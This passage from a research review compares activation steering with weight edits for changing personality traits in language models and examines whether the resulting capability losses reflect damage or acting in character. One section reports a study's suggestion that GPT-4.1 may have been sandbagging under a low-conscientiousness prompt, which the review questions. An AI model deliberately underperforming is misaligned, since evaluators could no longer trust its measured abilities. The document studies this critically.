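Editing the weights of a layer's feedforward network can change its output in two ways, through the neurons' values and through the output matrix. Steering the network's input can change the neurons' values, but it can't reproduce the effect of changing the output matrix. Steering the network's output can reproduce both effects. Adila and colleagues recommend steering the output of the whole layer, which also covers changes to attention.

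This equivalence can fail when the edit is large, because the approximation ignores terms that grow faster than the edit. It can also fail because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. For example, a layer might turn a number x into x + F(x), where F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 as it is. Fine-tuning the output weight gives x + aF(x), which can change the result for 1 but not for −1. Steering that multiplies the whole sum by b scales both results, so neither edit can reproduce everything the other can.

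Adila and colleagues tested trained steering on six reasoning tasks in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the vector added at each layer depended on the input, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. When they trained a single fixed vector for each layer, accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points lower than full fine-tuning. So even a trained fixed vector can't do everything a weight edit can. But these scores measure how well the models learned the task, not what they lost on others, and none of the tests involved a personality trait.

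### Prompting, LoRA and steering on the Big Five

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared three ways of raising each Big Five trait in Gemma-2-2B-IT and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct:

- Prompting gave the model examples of all five traits and told it to adopt one of them.
- LoRA trained a rank-64 adapter for each trait on high-trait answers.
- Steering added a vector built from both high-trait and low-trait answers, scaled to a length of 1 and then multiplied by a strength of 100 to 250.

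A classifier scored the trait from 0 to 1. The capability tests were 350 MMLU questions (50 from each of seven subjects) and 53 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The models had to reason step by step before answering. The table shows the results for Gemma. MMLU accuracy is also on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of −0.45 is a loss of 45 percentage points. The loss per unit is the MMLU loss divided by the trait gain.

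| Trait | LoRA: trait gain | LoRA: MMLU change | LoRA: loss per unit | Steering: trait gain | Steering: MMLU change | Steering: loss per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.97 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.44 | −0.45 | 1.02 |
| Neuroticism | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Openness | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.43 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
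| Conscientiousness | 0.78 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.29 | −0.43 | 1.48 |

For every trait except openness, LoRA changed the trait more than steering did and lost less accuracy, which favors LoRA without relying on the loss per unit of trait change. On openness, steering lost 3 points of accuracy and LoRA lost 9, and steering also lost less per unit. But with 350 questions and a single run, the 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

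LoRA lowered MMLU scores by an average of 0.07, compared with 0.26 for steering, and produced a larger average trait gain (0.74 compared with 0.39). Prompting did about as well as LoRA, with an average MMLU loss of 0.07 and an average trait gain of 0.69. GAIA accuracy fell by an average of 5.6 points with LoRA and 7.4 with steering, a difference of about one question.

The paper's conclusions conflict with these figures. In their discussion, Handa and colleagues write that LoRA consistently causes larger losses, particularly on Gemma's MMLU and GAIA scores, and that steering is a middle ground. Their results section correctly describes the MMLU losses as larger for steering, but anyone who read only the abstract or discussion would get the wrong idea of which method caused more capability loss in this experiment.

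They also rank the methods by a stability score, which puts steering towards conscientiousness first even though it lowered MMLU accuracy by 43 points. The score includes changes on BBQ, a test of social bias, which reach 30 on their scale, while the MMLU changes are all below 0.5. The BBQ changes therefore probably dominate the score, and it isn't a useful measure of capability loss.

The 45-point drop on MMLU probably put the steered model below the 25% expected from guessing, since a model with 2 billion parameters is unlikely to have scored 70% or more before steering. The steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions, so some of the drop may not reflect lost knowledge.

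The steering may also have been much too strong. Handa and colleagues searched for the strength that produced the trait most effectively, without limiting capability loss. Soo and colleagues, who also used vectors of length 1, had found that Gemma-2-2B's MMLU scores fell sharply at strengths between 50 and 150. The layers and exact points of addition differed, so the same thresholds may not apply, but weaker steering might have reduced capability much less. It would probably also have changed the traits less, so the results still favour LoRA for large trait changes but don't show which method is better for small ones.

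The methods also used different training data. The low-trait answers written by GPT-4.1 Mini were used to build the steering vectors but not to train the adapters. The contrast with these answers could have made the vectors more accurate or added irrelevant differences in style.

The main table has no steering results for LLaMA-3-8B, so it is unknown whether the result holds for a larger model. LoRA lowered that model's MMLU accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, with an average trait gain of 0.75. This loss is much smaller than in Gemma, so steering might also have done less damage in the larger model.

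### Comparing text quality at equal levels of emotion

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested emotion steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three of their settings changed the emotion by almost the same amount. GPT-4o again judged the free-text answers and scored their quality out of 5. The last column shows how often the model chose the intended emotion when asked a multiple-choice question about its own state.

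| Method | Answers with the emotion | Fluency | Coherence | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 | 100% |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 | 98.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 | 46.7% |

Compared with no edit, steering lowered fluency by 0.7 points and coherence by 0.8, while fine-tuning lowered them by 0.2 and 0.4. The two methods changed the model by similar amounts when judged by its free text, but fine-tuning changed it much less when judged by self-report.

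The steering vector and the fine-tuned model also came from different collections of text. A supplementary experiment removes this difference by using EmoTranslate, the collection of neutral and emotional sentence pairs, for both. It also uses a different judge model. The unedited model scored 4.5 for fluency and 4.4 for coherence. The steered model expressed the emotion in 72.7% of answers and scored 3.9 for fluency and 3.5 for coherence. The fine-tuned model expressed it in 71.9% of answers and scored 4.5 and 4.1. This is the best evidence in the study that fine-tuning can reduce fluency and coherence less than steering does for the same change.

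Fine-tuning did much worse with other training data. A model fine-tuned on CARER, a collection of short social media posts, expressed the right emotion in only 33.7% of answers and scored 2.0 for fluency and 1.1 for coherence. A steering vector built from the same posts reached 84.1% and scored 3.8 for fluency and 3.2 for coherence. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate everything about its examples, including careless writing. A steering vector is less affected because building it mostly cancels out the features that posts share across all the emotions.

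The training method also mattered. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, produced the emotion in 57.8% of answers. It changed emotion less than steering did, yet coherence fell slightly lower, to 3.8.

Human ratings are another reason for caution. Five of the researchers compared pairs of answers from different methods, and they picked the steered model's answers as the more emotional more often than the fine-tuned model's. If they were right, GPT-4o had not matched the two methods exactly, and the fine-tuned model may have stayed fluent partly because it expressed less emotion.

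The results for extraversion were the opposite of those for emotions. When both methods were used at strengths that preserved text quality, steering a few layers changed the model's responses to everyday situations and its writing style more than fine-tuning did, although fine-tuning did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire.

### Building weight edits from steering vectors

Preventative steering is a weight edit, even though it uses a steering vector. Researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it when training ends, so any lasting effect is in the weights.

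One experiment compared ordinary steering with another method of reducing hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers first trained the model on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, using 20 versions of a question and answer for each. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. The researchers then used each method to bring its hallucination score back to the original level of about 20 out of 100.

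| Method | Steering strength | Accuracy on new facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0 | 93% | Not applicable |
| Steering at run time, after fine-tuning | 2.0 | 37% | Substantial loss |
| Preventative steering, during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79% | Largely preserved |

The two steering methods can be compared directly because they reduced hallucination by the same amount. Preventative steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, compared with 56 points for steering at run time.

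A simplified example shows why preventative steering might do less harm than steering at run time. Suppose fine-tuning moves activations 3 units towards hallucination on factual questions, but only 1 unit on algebra. Subtracting 3 units at run time corrects the factual questions but leaves algebra at −2. In preventative steering, the vector supplies the 3 units during training, so fine-tuning should change the weights little in that direction. Removing the vector afterwards leaves both factual questions and algebra close to where they started.

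True and invented statements about recent events are both unfamiliar to the model, so steering against hallucination may make it less likely to state facts it has retained. Some of the 56-point loss on the new facts could therefore be a direct effect of the trait change. The MMLU results show that steering at run time also did broader damage, which might have been smaller if the researchers had steered a few layers instead of all of them.

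Preventative steering can also lower a trait that the training data would not have raised. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on ordinary medical answers or on its own answers, adding the vector during training reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their normal levels to nearly zero, with a negligible change in MMLU score. Preventative steering could therefore edit traits in general, though it still requires a training run.

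Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, create a weight edit from a steering vector without any training. For each attention head and feed-forward neuron with output weights W, they add

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to a length of 1, and k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled in the same way. This edit increases or decreases what a component already contributes in the direction of the trait. If λ is set to increase contributions by half, a contribution of 2 becomes 3, but a contribution of 0 stays at 0. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases. The number λ is zero for components whose average output is nearly unrelated to the vector, so the edit leaves them unchanged.

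At equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. This supports the idea that using the vector more selectively reduces damage. Sun, Yan and colleagues did not test Big Five traits, which may involve more of the model's components.

### What the comparisons leave open

Overall, the evidence favours weight edits, but each comparison has its own limitation.

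| Comparison | What was matched | Lower cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five in Gemma-2-2B | Nothing, but LoRA changed every trait more | LoRA for four of five traits | Steering may have been too strong |
| Emotions in Llama-3.1-8B | Emotion in free text | Fine-tuning, with suitable data | No test of knowledge or reasoning |
| Extraversion in Llama-3.1-8B | Text quality | Steering a few layers | No test of knowledge or reasoning |
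| Hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination score | Preventative steering | Run-time steering used every layer |
| Steer2Edit | Performance on other tasks | Weight edit | No personality traits |

These results show that a well-chosen weight edit can cause less capability loss than a particular form of steering. Weight edits can't always cause less, though, because adding a fixed vector to the activations is equivalent to storing a constant in the model.

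The choice of capability test may also favour weight edits. Fine-tuning for warmth left most models' MMLU scores intact but made their answers in conversation less accurate, so MMLU alone could miss much of the capability loss from LoRA. Steering affects every token it is applied to, including those in exam questions, so MMLU may capture more of the loss it causes.

A better experiment would use the same high-trait and low-trait texts to build a steering vector and train an adapter. It would apply each at several strengths and choose the layers where steering works best within a set limit on capability loss. Researchers could then compare the two methods at strengths that produce the same trait score in free text, measuring capability on both benchmarks and ordinary conversations. They would also need a neutral adapter and random vectors to separate the capability loss caused by the trait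 from the loss caused by the method.

### Reversibility

Steering vectors and separate LoRA adapters are easy to remove because they leave the original weights unchanged. However, text the model writes before they are removed stays in the conversation and can influence later answers.

A developer can subtract a merged adapter only if they have kept a copy of it, and small rounding errors may remain. Undoing full fine-tuning requires either the old weights or a record of every change. Undoing preventative steering requires the same, because removing the vector at the end of training doesn't remove what the weights have learned.

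Some weight edits destroy information. Directional ablation, for example, removes everything that a weight matrix W writes along a direction v̂:

W′ = W − v̂v̂ᵀW

Many different original matrices would give the same W′, so nobody can recover W from W′ alone.

Further training isn't a reliable way to undo an edit either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested steering built into the weights of five models with up to 14 billion parameters. The weight changes survived routine fine-tuning, even in runs where the model returned to its earlier behaviour. A model that has lost the edited trait may therefore still contain the edit, and a personality test wouldn't reveal it. Finding out whether any capability loss also remains would require a separate test.

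An edit that is easy to remove can also cause less capability loss in practice. A developer could apply a vector or separate adapter in casual conversation and switch it off for mathematics, which isn't possible with an edit merged into the weights. But this requires a reliable way to tell the two kinds of request apart, and it doesn't help when one request needs both the edited trait and mathematical skill, such as a request to comfort a student while correcting their algebra.

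## Whether the model is damaged or acting in character

A better editing method can reduce a capability loss only if the loss comes from the editing method and not from the trait it produces. Suppose an edit makes a model less conscientious and its mathematics score falls. The edit may have disrupted the computation that solves the problems. Or the model may still be able to solve them but answer as a careless person would. In that case, any method that produced the same trait would lower the score, even if it changed nothing else.

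### Four tests

The two explanations predict different results in four tests.

| Test | If the edit disrupted the computation | If the model is acting in character |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the unedited model to show the same trait | Little or no loss | A similar loss |
| Add a random vector of equal length (or, for a weight edit, train a neutral adapter) | A similar loss | Little or no loss |
| Read the answer from the edited model's activations | The correct answer is often missing | The correct answer is usually there |
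| Ask the edited model to check its work | It corrects few errors | It corrects many errors, if the request overrides the character |

None of these is decisive alone. Comparing an edit with a prompt works only if the prompt changes the trait as much as the edit does, which was the weakness of the comparison between prompting and feature steering. A harmless random vector doesn't rule out damage, because some directions do more harm than others of the same length.

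Researchers read an answer from activations by training a simple classifier to predict the correct option from one layer's activations, then testing it on new questions. Suppose an edit lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, but the classifier still finds the correct option 78% of the time. The model has then computed most of the answers it fails to give. It could be acting in character, but the edit could also have damaged the later layers that turn the answer into text. If the classifier's accuracy also fell to 60%, damage would be more likely.

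It is hard to tell damage from acting by asking the model to check its work, because a model playing a careless character may also check carelessly. Researchers should therefore count the right answers the model abandons as well as the wrong ones it corrects.

Some models recover while an edit is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used feature steering to push models off topic. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted its answer in 3.8% of cases, with remarks such as "wait, that's not right", and smaller models did so less often. Steering can therefore leave enough of the computation intact for a model to correct itself. But the steering didn't target a personality trait, and a model may be less likely to correct an answer that fits its character.

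### Lower scores from a prompt alone

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) lowered benchmark scores without editing weights or activations. They gave five models a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the question. The prompt for low conscientiousness told the model to match a description that included "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy". Other prompts asked for high or medium levels of each Big Five trait. The models answered MMLU questions without worked examples, at temperature 0. A 300-item questionnaire measured each trait from 1 to 5.

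| Model | MMLU, no personality prompt | MMLU, medium conscientiousness | MMLU, low conscientiousness | Measured conscientiousness under the low prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 67.8 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.8 | 76.2 | 69.8 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5 | 62.0 | 58.9 | 1.28 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89.0 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 1.27 |

The medium prompt is a useful control because it adds a similar description but no instruction to be careless. Compared with this control, low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4.1's score by 16.6 points and DeepSeek-V3's by only 0.3, although both models described themselves as extremely careless. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 fell from 83.2% to 44.4%, while Llama-3-8B rose by 1 point. Fitz and colleagues call the effect of low conscientiousness catastrophic, a description that fits GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B but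 not the other three models.

They suggest that GPT-4.1 may have been sandbagging, or performing below its actual ability. But another of their prompts asked for low conscientiousness together with low agreeableness and high extraversion, and GPT-4.1's MMLU score was still 83.7%, less than a point below normal. Its measured conscientiousness was almost as low under that prompt, at 1.17, so a careless self-description wasn't enough to cause the large loss. The extra adjectives may have weakened the effect on exam questions, or the shorter prompt may have led to more answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

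The size of the effect may also depend on the prompt's wording. Fitz and colleagues repeated the comparison with changes to the prompt's tone, word order and ending. Their results table shows an average MMLU gap of 4.0 points between high and low conscientiousness, but the calculation in the text uses 14.6.

A different prompt gives better evidence of errors made in character. When told to be disagreeable, with adjectives such as "immoral" and "unkind", GPT-4.1 dropped from 71.4% to 41.3% on everyday moral judgements. It lost only 0.8 points on MMLU, so it could still read questions and choose options. The moral questions ask whether an action is wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. A score this far below 50% suggests that the model could still tell the answers apart and often chose the one that suited an unkind character.

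The low-conscientiousness prompt also shows why asking a model to check its work can mislead. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 that its answer to a factual question was wrong, it changed the answer 9.5% of the time without a personality prompt and 98.8% with this one. About 64% of its first answers under this prompt were correct, so most of the answers it changed were probably right. The prompt's description began with "extremely unsure", and a model playing an unsure character may abandon any answer when challenged.

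These experiments show that a character can lower a benchmark score without an edit. They don't show that an edit for low conscientiousness lowers scores for the same reason, because the edit may also disrupt calculations that the prompt leaves intact. The loss from prompting is an estimate of how much the character alone might lower the score, but only for the same model, benchmark and level of the trait. For example, one neuron edit for low conscientiousness lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score on GSM8K by 29 points, while the prompt lowered its score on MMLU by 4.6 points. The difference could come from damage or from the different tests.

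### Steered students and graders

The opposite-trait control described earlier also helps distinguish damage from acting in character. Damage should lower scores whether the edit is toward the trait or its opposite, while acting in character should often raise scores in one case and lower them in the other.

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, found both patterns when they steered models doing schoolwork. They built vectors for seven traits: evil, apathetic, hallucinating, humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic. They added each vector at strengths of 2 and −2 to the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. The models wrote short answers to ten science and English exam questions for pupils in grades 8 to 10, producing 100 answers per setting. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

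In Qwen3-4B, steering towards a trait changed the average grade by 0.17, and steering towards humour lowered it by 0.42. Steering towards the opposites lowered grades for all seven traits, and "serious" and "factual" were among the most harmful. A serious or factual student has no obvious reason to write worse answers, so this is good evidence against a purely in-character explanation. Wu and Henriksson also conclude that the steering vectors often act as disturbances rather than controlled changes of style.

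The bad answers give more mixed evidence. Some contained leaked planning notes or contradictions, which suggests damage. Others contained made-up evidence or facts with a harmful slant, as a hallucinating or evil character's answers would. The experiment didn't include a random vector or a prompted version of each trait for comparison, so it can't show how much each kind of failure contributed to the capability loss.

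Qwen3-32B had no significant losses, but the steering may have been weaker relative to its activations. Wu and Henriksson used the same strength for every model without adjusting for the length of the vectors or the usual size of the activations, so the result doesn't establish that larger models resist damage.

English answers changed more than science answers, with average changes of 0.26 and 0.07 in Qwen3-4B. English answers require more interpretation, which gives a character more room to affect them but may also depend on more of the model's computation being intact. The prompts also included the grading rules, so a model could have found some of the facts for a science answer in them.

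In the second experiment, the steered models graded 4,500 generated answers. Models steered towards evil or impoliteness tended to give lower marks, while those steered towards goodness or optimism gave higher ones. The largest change was in gpt-oss-20b, where steering away from evil raised the average mark by 0.23. These results fit a change of character much better than general damage, but they don't show whether the models could still recognise a bad answer.

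### Sceptical personas and factual answers

An edit can also make a model disagree more without giving it better judgement. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested this by steering Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B towards three sceptical roles: Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. They took the role vectors from a public collection; none had been designed to reduce sycophancy. They compared them with a standard vector built by contrastive activation addition (CAA) from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

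The main test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion. The researchers measured each model's sycophancy as the log-probability of the answer that matched this opinion minus that of the other answer, so a negative change means less sycophancy.

| Measure | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user before steering | 59.7% | 84% |
| Average reduction from sceptical roles, relative to CAA | 68% | 98% |
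| Average change from random vectors of equal length | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Distance of sceptical roles from the random average, in standard deviations | 2.5 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.7 |

Random vectors hardly affected Gemma but made Qwen noticeably less sycophantic. Qwen began with a strong tendency to agree, so disrupting that tendency could bring its answers closer to an even split. This would look like greater independence even if the model had become less able to judge the question. The reduction in Gemma's sycophancy is therefore better evidence of a specific effect.

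Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims to see whether the sceptical models also rejected true statements. Qwen answered all 16 correctly when steered towards Skeptic or Judge. An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* claimed that sceptical personas maintained accuracy when the user was right, "unlike CAA". The later version doesn't support that contrast, because Qwen also got all 16 right when steered with the CAA vector and when unsteered.

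The result is encouraging but weak evidence that editing preserved ability. A model with an error rate of 17% would get 16 out of 16 right about one time in 20. The claims also tested easy facts, such as whether water is a chemical element. An AI reviewer graded the answers knowing which edit had produced each one, and three answers for Devil's Advocate remained unresolved. The researchers didn't test general capability.

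They also found that a role's name doesn't reliably predict what its vector does. Steering towards Scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from Scientist reduced it. Strong steering towards Pacifist damaged Qwen, making it repeat "the truth that is the truth" rather than act like a pacifist. Researchers therefore have to check that a vector produced the named character before they explain a loss by what that character would do.

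Sycophancy is still a promising case for reading answers from activations. Kelkar and colleagues cite evidence that models often represent the correct answer internally, but a learned preference for agreement overrides it. Reading answers from the activations of a model edited to be more agreeable would show whether its extra errors arise the same way.

### Social traits and reasoning

A correlation between personality and test scores can't show whether a model is damaged or acting in character, because whatever changed the personality may also have changed the scores. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) claim that weaker social traits improve complex reasoning, which they call the "Suppression Advantage". They trained 11 versions of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, such as legal opinions, novels or programming forums, using about 69 million tokens for each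 version. They compared the models' Big Five questionnaire scores with their accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

Their main example is the Technical Communicator, which was trained on programming questions and code. It had low extraversion and agreeableness, and it scored higher on MMLU-Pro than most of the other versions. But the original Llama-3-8B was more extraverted and more agreeable, and it scored higher in all seven subject groups. The Legal Analyst was slightly less agreeable than the Technical Communicator, yet it scored 24.7% in science and mathematics, while the Technical Communicator scored 27.4%.

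More extraverted models did better on MMLU-Pro, with correlations of 0.43 in science and mathematics and 0.48 in social science. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because extraverted models write more and so reason at greater length. However, neither correlation is statistically significant, because with 12 models the usual test requires a correlation of about 0.58.

Most of the relationship between extraversion and accuracy depends on one model, the original Llama-3-8B, which had both the highest extraversion and the highest score in science and mathematics. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published scores falls from 0.43 to −0.06 for science and mathematics, and from 0.48 to about 0.1 for social science. The original is also the only model that received no further training. That training may have lowered the other models' extraversion scores and accuracy without either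 affecting the other.

Even among the 11 trained versions, the choice of training text can affect both personality and reasoning. A model trained on programming forums could become less sociable because the exchanges are blunt, and better at reasoning because the forums contain worked solutions to technical problems. All the versions come from one base model, so they provide no evidence that the pattern would appear in another, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

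Experiments that change a social trait directly give little support to the claimed advantage. Fitz and colleagues found that prompting for either low agreeableness or low extraversion lowered MMLU scores in all five models. Both neuron edits described earlier also reduced GSM8K scores more when they lowered extraversion than when they raised it. In the warmth study, cold-trained models sometimes answered more accurately, but that training also taught them to be direct and concise. A causal test would raise and lower extraversion in several base models, keep the subject matter of the training text the same, and include a neutral edit of each model.

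### Which losses have an explanation

The clearest cases of damage are answers that no character would give, such as the humorous Qwen model's endless repetition of "like" and the loops from the Pacifist vector. The BBH losses from neuron edits also point to damage, because they appeared at both ends of every trait. Llama-3.3-70B's 16-point loss on MMLU under one form of honesty steering is probably damage too, since an honest character has no obvious reason to fail chemistry questions. Steering with random vectors would help confirm this.

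The evidence that models make errors because they are acting in character is strongest for prompted models, particularly for the moral judgements of GPT-4.1 when prompted to be disagreeable. Among edited models, the harsh and lenient graders fit this explanation best. Warmth training may fit it too, because prompting for warmth also reduced accuracy in some but not all cases.

We still don't know what caused most of the other losses, including those from neuron edits for low conscientiousness and from feature steering towards humour or emotion. None of these experiments applied all four tests to the same edit. Llama-3-8B would be a practical model to start with, because researchers have already made it less conscientious with prompts, neuron edits and adapters. They could make the model equally unconscientious with each method, give each version the same GSM8K problems, and then use random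 edits and a classifier on the activations to investigate any loss that the prompt doesn't reproduce.
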